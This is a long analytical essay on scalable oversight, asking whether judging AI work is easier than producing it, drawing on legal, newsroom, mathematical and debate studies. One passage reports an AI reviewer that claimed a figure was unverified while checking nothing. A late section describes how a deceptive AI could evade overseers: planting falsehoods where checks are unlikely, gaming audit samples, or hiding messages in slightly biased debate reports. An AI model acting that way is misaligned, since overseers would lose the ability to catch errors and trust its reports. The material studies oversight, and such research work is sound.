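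It also helps to know where an AI tends to fail, because reviewers can then check those places and skip the rest. Bastani and Cachon therefore argue that an AI with predictable weaknesses can be better for a firm than one that is equally reliable at everything, according to Wharton. At Bay City News, for example, an editor could expect more errors in a court brief than in a basketball brief. If the AI made the same number of errors but spread them evenly, the editor would have to check every brief with equal care.

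Telling reviewers to be careful may help less than removing misleading claims about accuracy. In the experiment where Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafter's error rate was far lower than it was, 40 of the reviews included an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the AI wrote that the stated rate was unverified and then checked nothing. It could recognise the error when it looked, since across the experiment's three conditions it corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it opened a line that exposed it. Lijo also cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's ability to find faults, while a warning about it did not. Nobody has shown that editors would respond the same way, but a newsroom could easily test this by giving half its editors AI drafts without any claim about the tool's accuracy.

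Automating the search would have helped Ars Technica more than making it faster, because searching a blog post already took only seconds. A publishing system could require a source for every quotation, search that source for the exact words, and hold back the article if they were missing. That would have stopped the invented Shambaugh quotations, and the Poilievre quotation too if the reporter had to supply a transcript. For Rosenbaum's book, the publisher would have had to run the search on the final proofs, after the AI had made its last changes.

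## The claim that judging work is easier than producing it

A lawyer who checks an AI-drafted brief could have written it herself, though more slowly. But many AI researchers are preparing for systems that do work no person could do, such as writing a program too complex for any team to follow. People would still have to judge that work to train the system and to decide whether to use its output. Researchers call methods for supervising AI on such tasks scalable oversight. The main proposals all rely on a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an output is easier than producing it. Without this gap, people could supervise AI only on tasks they could do themselves.

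### Where the methods depend on the claim

OpenAI trained ChatGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell which answer is better. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI act as people intend), predicted in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that the method would start to fail as AI took on harder tasks, because people don't get better at judging as AI improves.

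Other methods give the judge an AI assistant. In critique, which researchers have tested with human judges, a model points out possible flaws in a piece of work and a person checks whether they are real. Leike's example is a large program with subtle bugs. A person might never find them all, but she can quickly confirm one if a model identifies the faulty line and an input that makes it fail. The judge only has to assess the flaws the model reports, so any that the model misses can still go undetected.

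Recursive reward modelling works in stages. People train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, use it to help judge harder tasks, and train the next assistant on those. At every stage, judging the work with an assistant's help has to stay easier than producing it. Leike acknowledged that supervisors may not know which stage a task belongs to, and so may not know when to trust the assistant. An AI that could tell which tasks its supervisors can judge might do good work only on those.

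In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which is right. This works only if comparing the arguments is easier than working out the answer. A member of Leike's audience said that when physicists discuss quantum gravity, which he doesn't really understand, he already tries to get two of them to argue.

A mathematical result from 1990, raised in the same discussion, gives debate some support. It shows that a weak checker who can ask random follow-up questions can verify far more than one who only reads a finished proof, including, in principle, that White can win from a given chess position. But the method works by translating the claim into algebra, where one lie forces the liar to tell bigger and bigger ones. The speaker had looked for an equivalent in ordinary arguments and hadn't found one.

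### Leike's evidence

Leike made the fullest case for the claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a December 2022 essay. He proposes that AI do most alignment research while people focus on evaluating it. He argues that in many fields evaluating work is easier than doing it. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend much less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. If those assessments were worthless, he reasons, firms that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

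His best figures come from the AI conference NeurIPS. He estimates that writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing one takes 12 hours, split among four reviewers. Despite the short review time, separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree and both be wrong, for example by missing the same invented references. Deciding whether a paper deserves a place at a conference is also easier than finding out whether its results are true.

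Leike himself lists exceptions to the claim. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Buyers can't test nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and low-quality products flood the market. Two other exceptions matter more for AI. A malicious system could hide a flaw where evaluators don't think to look, for instance by manipulating the random numbers used to train another model. And if a program might be dangerous to run, reviewers have to judge it only by reading the code. Leike concedes that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

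Leike doesn't claim to have proved that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. If it weren't easier, he argues, human researchers would have the same trouble, because anyone who solved alignment couldn't convince the others. This argument gives a reason to hope the claim is true but no evidence for it. Leike later said, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that alignment is still "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman.

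### Four different gaps

People who say that judging work is easier than producing it may be comparing steps of computation, a model's answers, hours of human work or money. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that even researchers who study only language models mean several different things by this claim. The table separates four versions that matter for oversight.

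| Gap | What it compares | Judging is easier | Judging is not easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Steps needed to check a solution and to find one | Large sudoku puzzles, as most computer scientists believe | Deciding whether any given program ever stops |
| Inside a model | A model's accuracy before and after it filters its own answers | Small sudokus, for a large model | The same sudokus, for smaller models |
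| Human | Hours to judge a piece of work and to produce it | Most professional tasks in GDPval | A single fact that takes one lookup either way |
| Economic | Cost of human checking and of AI generation | A result that takes AI a day to find and a person a minute to test | The same GDPval tasks |

The computational gap concerns NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. To check a completed sudoku, you look at each row, column and box once, whereas filling in a very large one may require trying an enormous number of combinations. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. The theory describes how the work grows as puzzles get larger, so it doesn't predict how well a particular person or model will check a particular puzzle.

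Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap inside a model. They had a model write 128 answers to each question, score them all, and discard those with low scores. The gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the remaining answers} - \text{accuracy of all the answers}$$

On four-by-four sudokus, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of puzzles before filtering and about 26% after. A version about a tenth of the size solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. Checking a sudoku is easy in theory, but the smaller model couldn't do it reliably enough to help.

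On trivia questions, none of the Qwen-2 models gained as much as one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and that checking adds little. Davidson and colleagues did find a gap for facts in newer models. When they asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they showed the model a score and asked whether that score was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones.

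The two results may not conflict. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, which it presumably found plausible, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores. The two studies also used models of different ages.

Davidson and colleagues also trained smaller models on invented facts. The models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, and with enough training most of them could do both. When the researchers then trained them on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct. A model that checks a news item from memory could therefore approve an outdated figure.

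Song and colleagues also found that filtering helped less when they kept the checking model the same but used a stronger model to write the answers, because the stronger model's errors were harder to detect. People overseeing AI are in the position of that checking model, since their abilities stay about the same while AI improves. The experiment covered only two families of older models, though, and none of the models had an assistant.

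The break-even condition depends on whether people can review a draft faster than they can do the task by hand. In GDPval they could, since reviewing took about a quarter as long, even though it took 24 times as long as generating the draft with AI.

Leike's examples therefore support different claims, since the theory of NP concerns computation and the NeurIPS figures concern human hours. Critique and recursive reward modelling also require an AI assistant to find the flaws in another AI's work, and neither example shows whether it can.

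### A program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the claim that judging work is generally easier than producing it. He noted that the complexity class NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples drawn from it are bound to make checking look easy.

His counterexample is about programs that halt, which means they eventually stop. Such a program is easy to write, since it can just print a word and end. But no method can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the method on its own code, then ran forever if the answer was "halts" and stopped if it was "runs forever". The method would give the wrong answer for that program.

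The two tasks aren't quite parallel, as some commenters objected, because the writer chooses one program while the checker has to handle any program. The program that prints a word is as easy to check as to write. One commenter suggested a better example. Multiplying two large primes takes a moment, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a given large number is the product of exactly two primes. Even then, the writer can make checking easy by supplying the two primes.

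Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, made a similar point in reply, that a judge can reject hard cases instead of settling them. If she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one so close to six inches that she would need precise instruments to check it, she can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if she asks for a program that halts and gets one that halts only if the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, she can ask for another program.

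But asking again takes time. If she can be sure of only one output in five and spends 20 minutes on each, she needs 100 minutes on average to get one she can accept. That is worthwhile only if doing the work by hand would take longer. The strategy also assumes that she knows when she is unsure. The editors who passed invented quotations had no doubts, because the text read well.

Wentworth gave the related answer that an adversary would look for wrong outputs that seem clear to the judge, who would have no reason to send them back. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss some errors. If missing one meant a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either. He argued that people need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud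 to delegate work to AI.

Their main disagreement was about flaws that someone has already pointed out. Christiano accepted that security holes are very hard to find, but argued that a reported one is usually easy to confirm. Even if the explanation is hard to follow, whoever found the hole can demonstrate it by attacking the program. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

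Wentworth considered the lack of counterexamples weak evidence, since people would rarely notice a flaw too subtle to confirm. He pointed to juries, which hear both sides and are still unreliable. Christiano answered that researchers could look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. He argued that if flaws were often hard to confirm, there should be many that are neither obvious nor impossible to confirm.

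Christiano has the stronger argument about individual flaws, at least in software, where a demonstration can settle whether a flaw is real. But as another commenter pointed out, confirming every reported flaw doesn't establish that no others exist. A lawyer can quickly confirm that her brief omits a case once someone names it, but she has no similarly quick way to confirm that it omits nothing else.

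How much this matters depends on the harm a remaining flaw would do. If an AI critic finds 90% of flaws, a program with ten will have one left on average. That may be acceptable in a photo editor, but not in software meant to confine a dangerous AI.

### Refrigerators and air conditioners

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth applies the argument to household goods. He believes that if he thoroughly investigated his keyboard, monitor, refrigerator or other purchases, he would usually find a fault he would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He and Christiano had already argued about single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow indoor air outside and so draw warm air into the house. Wentworth expects people to accept faulty alignment research from AI, as they accept faulty goods, because they don't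 know what to look for.

Nobody in the discussion had counted the faults. Wentworth said his view was testable but expensive to test. Researchers could choose products at random, give an engineer a day to examine each, and ask buyers what they would have paid to avoid the faults. One commenter, by contrast, said that looking into popular products had mostly taught him about clever features he hadn't noticed.

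Even if Wentworth is right about the faults, they show only that buyers judge badly, and judging can still be much easier than producing. Someone who chooses a refrigerator in an hour may overlook a noisy compressor, but building a better refrigerator would take her far longer than finding the fault. Both men could therefore be right, in which case delegation would save a lot of effort but leave hidden faults. People can live with a noisy refrigerator, but a hidden fault in alignment research might do serious damage before anyone found it.

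Wentworth also argues that most practical problems lie outside NP. For example, he can't write down a test that only the best refrigerator for his long-term values would pass. A commenter replied that this isn't a mathematical problem, so the theory of NP doesn't apply to it. That seems right, and it weakens Leike's use of NP as evidence about research, because "good alignment research" has no precise test either.

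### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics does have precise tests. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems can write a statement and its proof in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to check every step. The result doesn't depend on how confusing the proof is to a human reader.

This mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture is roughly the claim that a problem of satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation. OpenAI published a version of the proof that passed Lean's checks.

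Human readers had a much harder time. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, but she found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". The paper relied on earlier work without explaining how it avoided known impossibility results. She had to ask OpenAI's Astra model for a clear statement of what one central component did, which the model produced by combining claims from all over the paper.

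A judge who had only the paper and rejected whatever she couldn't follow would have rejected a correct proof. Asking for a version that Lean could check solved the problem, so Christiano's advice worked here. But Lean's check only establishes that the conjecture is true, and Moshkovitz still has to study the paper if she wants to know why it is true.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is 166 pages long. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), John D. Cook roughly estimated that people would need 132,800 hours, or 800 hours per page, to write a formal version by hand. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. The comparison shows how much faster formal checking has become, but it overstates the time saved compared with ordinary refereeing. Human referees don't normally write formal proofs. They read the paper, which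 takes far less time but is also less reliable.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean's definitions can differ from everyday mathematics in small ways. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A statement that involves subtraction may therefore be provable in Lean but mean something slightly different from what its author intended. The kernel can't detect this, because the proof of the wrong statement is valid. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) made the same point about OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another conjecture about how hard some problems are to solve.

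Checking the statement takes much less reading than checking the proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an earlier OpenAI release came with a file listing its twelve main results in formal language, so a mathematician could read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. She may also have to read the definitions they use. Checking a statement is easiest for a famous conjecture, because experts agreed long ago on what it says. It is harder in Wentworth's example of outsourced software, where he thinks describing precisely what he wants from a program can take as much work as writing it.

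Many AI proofs don't yet have a formal version, so people still need to read them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a formal version "could have issues". *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI's account of its attempts at ten research problems early that year, acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

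### When people have to read the papers

Conferences that rely on human reviewers are already under strain. For its 2026 meeting, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an AI check of their mathematics. Authors and the trial's organisers saw the results, but the committee that selected papers did not, so authors could use the check to correct errors without harming their chances of acceptance.

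STOC 2027 had 1,665 papers on its public list of submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as each of the previous two meetings received. If each paper took 12 hours to review, as Leike assumed for NeurIPS, reviewing them all would take nearly 20,000 hours.

The programme committee introduced its new rules by explaining that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit no more than five papers, and the conference publishes all submissions with the authors' names. Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

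The video moves some of the work back to the author. An author who understands her paper can explain it fairly quickly, while one who had AI write it would first have to learn what it says. Reviewers can watch the video in much less time than they would need to read a proof. However, a clear explanation doesn't establish that the proof is correct, and an author could read out a script written by AI. Publishing the names may do more to discourage careless submissions, because colleagues will see who made them.

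Some legal scholars want to bring the reliability of proof checkers to law. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose that a language model translate legal rules into a formal language and that a separate program check the reasoning. For questions such as filing deadlines and tax calculations, the checker could prove that the answer follows from the formal rules. Work using Catala, an earlier language of this kind, has exposed a bug in the software that calculates French family benefits.

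The approach is less promising where lawyers can reasonably disagree. A rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles. In cases like the bicycle, the program could confirm only that an argument addresses every required point and that each step follows from the previous ones.

The translation also needs checking. In one test that Heydari and Leowald cite, 88.8% of a model's translations of French tax law were valid Catala code. These translations followed the language's grammar, but a grammatical translation can still misstate the law. In mathematics, reading twelve statements may be enough to rule out such mistakes. But a legal brief takes its premises from dozens of statutes and decisions, and somebody would have to compare each formal rule with its source.

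## What courts and newsrooms imply for overseeing AI

Lawyers and editors have been checking AI drafts for several years, but most methods of scalable oversight are still at the research stage. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, say there is no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production. The experience of courts and newsrooms suggests an argument about whether such methods can work:

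1. Overseeing AI requires human judgement that is both affordable and reliable.
2. In law and journalism, support and completeness checks can take nearly as much work as writing by hand, and people often skip even quick checks.
3. The AI work that people will have to oversee is at least as hard to check as a brief or a news story.
4. So nobody can assume that people will find it easier to judge AI's work than to produce it.

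Oversight may still work, but anyone whose plan assumes that judging AI output is easier than producing it has to measure this for the specific task.

Overseeing AI requires human judgement, but less than it might seem. Lean can check a proof and a test suite can check much of a program, which leaves people to confirm that the theorem or the tests express what they wanted. For other work, people have to judge the output themselves or establish that an AI judge is reliable.

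The claim about law and journalism is true only as a claim about what can happen. In GDPval, reviewing a draft took about a quarter as long as doing the task by hand, and the law students in the timed trials mostly saved time with AI. Checking took nearly as much effort as the work itself when someone had to read every source or find out what was missing. Skipped checks are well documented, but the records are of failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often people skip checks.

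The comparison with future AI work is the most doubtful part, because that work varies so much.

### Research with no source to look up

A lawyer can look up a case, and an editor can compare a summary with the recording of a meeting. New research often has no such record to check against. If an AI reports that a new training method makes models more honest, a reviewer may have to repeat the experiment, which could take far more time and computing than reading 25 court decisions.

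In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some kinds of research are harder to check than others. Some work only has to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. In ordinary empirical science, people also have to interpret the results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall strategy for building AI safely, they can only think about a claim and argue over it.

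Carlsmith considers much alignment research empirical and expects people to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. He is less confident about conceptual work, because people have disagreed about philosophy and politics for centuries without settling much.

Some evidence suggests that experts can judge empirical research consistently. For *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or quantitative social scientists independently rated 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If half of the pieces had been flawed, two reviewers would have agreed about 83% of the time, though they could have agreed on a wrong answer. For the NeurIPS committees that Leike cited, kappa comes to only about 0.39. The social scientists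 had a detailed rubric, which may explain much of the difference.

Carlsmith's distinction shows that empirical work is easier to evaluate than conceptual work, but not that evaluating it is easier than producing it. Physics and biology earned their good record over many years, as laboratories repeated one another's experiments, and a reviewer with a week can't rely on that process. Carlsmith also points out that people usually have reason to think a human colleague is trying to do good work, but may lack that evidence about an AI.

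Carlsmith's plan is to begin where checking is easiest. At first, supervisors would need to judge only research at the level of the best human experts, not that of a superhuman system. They could then have AI run many experiments on oversight itself to find out which methods also work for conceptual questions. This order makes sense because people can test the early results before relying on them. The plan would fail if building a trustworthy AI researcher required conceptual advances that people couldn't make or judge without AI's help, a possibility he accepts.

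### Checking 300 outputs instead of all of them

Courts penalise each bad filing, so a lawyer has to check every brief. Someone who trains or audits an AI often only needs to know how frequently it makes mistakes, and can learn that from a sample. If a share $p$ of all outputs contains an error, the chance of finding none in $n$ randomly chosen outputs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 outputs is $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049. So 300 checks without an error, as in the document review example, give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

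Sampling makes even slow checks practical. At 20 minutes each, 300 checks take 100 hours, or about a third of a second per output when spread over a million outputs. A team could give each sampled output a full completeness check, which no newsroom would have time to do for every story.

The result doesn't show that any particular output is correct, and at an error rate just below 1%, almost 10,000 of the million would still be wrong. That may be acceptable in training if the judges' mistakes are scattered, because scattered mistakes partly cancel out. But if judges consistently prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, training will make the model sound more confident.

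The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If she notices three quarters of them, finding no errors in 300 outputs shows only that the error rate is below about 1.3%. If she never notices a certain kind of error, she can't tell from the sample how common it is. To show that a dangerous error occurs in fewer than one output in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 checks, which would take 100,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

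### Sampling inside a single output

A reviewer can sometimes certify a single piece of work by sampling its parts. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an AI that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and checks it against fixed records.

If the schedule violates one of 20 requirements, checking a random requirement finds the conflict one time in 20. Picking at random each time, the organiser would need 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding it, whereas going through the list once takes 20. Sampling therefore saves work only if a false claim can be detected in many places, as it can in some mathematical problems. For example, a classic randomised test of whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly exposes any error at least half the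 time, so five tests miss it at most one time in 32.

Reviewers also make mistakes when checking. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues analyse, one failed check is enough to reject the work. If a reviewer wrongly fails 2% of sound citations and checks all 25 in each brief, she will reject about 40% of good briefs. With more checks, reviewers accept less bad work but also reject more good work.

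Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, found a way to make a false conclusion leave many traces. In their example, which is close to legal work, an AI reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. A human expert would have to read the same pages to confirm the answer.

In their method, the AI breaks the job into many small judgements, fixes its answer to each, and proves that the conclusion follows from those answers. The verifier then compares a few answers with human judgement. Before each question, the verifier restores the AI to a saved earlier state, so its reply can't depend on the other questions. The method works only if changing a small share of the judgements wouldn't change the conclusion. A false conclusion then requires many false judgements, so a random sample will probably include one.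 If more than 1% of the judgements would have to be false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one.

In the largest test, a direct calculation would have needed up to 67 million judgements. The verifier typically checked about 76, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. By the sampling formula, so few checks can give that much certainty only if a false result would require roughly 30% of the judgements to be false. An image classifier that recognises handwritten digits supplied the judgements, so the test didn't involve human mistakes.

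Debate also needs few human judgements, but its guarantees assume that one of the two AI systems argues for the truth. The rewinding method doesn't need that assumption, but it would fail if the AI could store notes somewhere the verifier didn't reset. Many important conclusions also depend on a single fact. A lawyer can be fined for citing one invented case, and overlooking one exception can reverse the answer to a legal question.

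### Giving the checker an assistant

If people check too slowly or unreliably, AI could help them. The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for the Los Angeles court is the best example so far, since it made law students faster and more accurate. Their figures imply about 89 failures to meet a legal requirement across the 204 case reviews in each group. Students without the assistant found about 67 of them, and students with it found about 75. The change in false alarms was larger, from about 130 to 70.

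On its own, though, the assistant was right about 93% of the time, and students who used it were right about 94%. They caught most of its mistakes but also overruled it in some cases where it was right. The court would have been nearly as accurate if it had accepted every recommendation.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested harder questions and got less encouraging results. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned an OpenAI chatbot for about seven minutes per question and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The chatbot's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have scored higher by accepting all of them.

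Half of these people first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but not clearly better overall.

In the second study, people had much more time and could use the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then aimed to spend about 20 minutes researching the question without AI. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer got 73%.

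The 106 freelancers spent about 1,700 hours checking GPT-4's answers, at 20 minutes per question, and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Checking also made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in an answer, even if the answer's conclusion was false.

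The Los Angeles tool gave students the supporting passage itself, while the freelancers' assistant gave them questions to research. Experts thought only about 40% of those questions were likely to help. No single web page held the answer, and the researchers had reworded many questions so that a search wouldn't find them. Oversight of new research will probably resemble the freelancers' task more often than the court's.

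### What debate adds

Debate has a longer experimental history. Most studies compare it with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer that researchers assign and that is wrong half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates didn't make judges more accurate in early experiments. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Later tests without a hidden text had mixed results.

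*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a trial in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns for each, and each person judged one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group. In the consultancy group it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to be meaningful.

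The 16-point rise exaggerates what the judges learned. The researchers chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and the judges' first answers were less accurate than random guessing. If the debate had only confused the judges into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the final 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

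Pooling several judges' answers and giving more weight to confident ones worked better, with 65.3% of the group decisions correct. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

| Experiment | Help | Accuracy before or without help | Accuracy with help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | Recommendations with highlighted sources | 88% | 94% | 93% |
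| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Conversation with a chatbot | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | GPT-4's answer, then web research | 73% | 73% to 74% | 75% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63% | 70% | – |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41% | 58% | – |

The debate studies have no accuracy figure for the AI alone because the researchers told it which side to defend. Assigning sides also makes consultancy easy to beat. Outside these studies, an AI model usually argues for the answer it would give anyway, which is right more than half the time. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than simply hearing a leading model's preferred answer.

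People can't judge every debate, so AI companies would like to use AI judges as well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of weaker judges with stronger models. In three pairings, debate cut the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. It made no difference in the other two. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%.

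A second model can also help decide which answers people should check. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable an answer's words are according to a second model. Given one wrong and one right answer from a general knowledge test, this measure ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for chance. The models were small, and 73% is far too low to approve an answer without further checks. The measure could still help an editor with time for ten checks choose which ten statements to look up.

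### Rejecting whatever is unclear

Christiano's advice is to reject unclear work. An overseer has more freedom to do this than a judge, who has to decide the case, or an editor, who needs the council story tonight. How well the advice works depends on whether people feel less sure when they are wrong.

Carro and colleagues asked their judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Judges who had read a debate were right in 61.3% of their answers, and in 74% of those they gave with a confidence of at least 75. Keeping only answers with a confidence of at least 85 discarded almost three quarters of them, and a quarter of those kept were still wrong.

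Confidence is therefore useful but far from sufficient. An overseer who accepted only work she felt at least 85% sure about would accept one in every three or four attempts, and in a quarter of those acceptances she would choose the wrong side. If she had researched the question, as Recchia's freelancers did, she might feel sure more often without being right more often.

### When an AI misleads on purpose

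The invented cases in court filings were accidents of text generation. ChatGPT was not trying to deceive Judge Castel when it made up the Varghese case, and a database lookup exposed the fabrication. An AI that wanted to mislead its overseers could cite real sources and put the falsehood where they were least likely to check. Experience from the courts may therefore make overseeing AI look easier than it will be.

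Deliberate deception would also weaken several of the methods above. A sample of 300 outputs gives a misleading error rate if the AI can tell which outputs people will examine. In Recchia's first study, many people who corrected the chatbot did so after noticing that it had contradicted itself, but an AI skilled at deception would avoid contradictions.

An AI may not even need to make false statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical form of debate in which one AI reports a probability for each step of a long calculation. A second AI can challenge any step, which the judge tests by sampling. Because samples vary, the judge has to tolerate small differences.

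Suppose, for illustration, that the judge tolerates differences of up to four percentage points. A debater could report 51% whenever the true probability is 50%, and each report would pass. Over hundreds of steps, reports that always err in the same direction can convey a message unrelated to the question, even when the debater wins and the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland and colleagues show that the amount of information conveyed grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the error.

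A news summary can mislead in a similar way if every fact in it is true but favours one candidate. It would pass both an existence check and a support check, and only a completeness check would reveal what the writer left out.

Holland and colleagues propose testing several steps together, because a lean of one point is too small to detect in a single step but shows up in the average of many. This takes the judge more work and covers only the strategy they studied, and they haven't tested it with people.

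### Making researchers explain what they approve

AI already produces more work than its developers can read. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They found that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects now leave fewer comments per line of code. That is only a rough sign of less careful review, since a reviewer can read code without commenting on it.

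One proposal is comprehension audits, in which independent auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. The auditors choose an experiment or a change to a training method, study it, and question the team for up to about 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to answer. Each important aspect, such as the design or the reasons for major decisions, needs at least one person who can explain it. Nobody has to explain the internal causes of a model's behavior, because researchers often don't know them.

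A team that fails has to pause any release that depends on the work until it can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Leading companies already report how much research they automate, but Bodkin and colleagues know of none that has promised to stop if its staff no longer understand the work.

The audits rely on sampling too. If a team would fail on a quarter of its projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it would fail on 5%, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. An audit programme can detect a general loss of understanding with fairly few audits, but most projects will never be audited.

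Like STOC's author videos, the audits move some of the checking back to the author but can't establish that the work is correct. They may also reduce the time AI saves, because a researcher may spend most of that time studying an experiment she has to understand as well as if she had designed it. The audits are still a proposal, and nobody has published a trial of their costs or results.

### Who would pay for the checking

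An AI company can hire people whose only job is to check AI output, give them enough time, and test them with planted errors. Most lawyers and reporters check their own work against a deadline, so dedicated checkers could probably do better than they have. The students in the Los Angeles study did well after 80 minutes of training.

Pay alone may not help much. In Recchia's first study, a possible bonus of £6 for good questioning had no measurable effect. In the second study, later participants received an extra $15 for every correct answer and still got only 74% to 75% right. The bonus gave them a reason to try hard, but they still lacked knowledge of surgery or Lojban.

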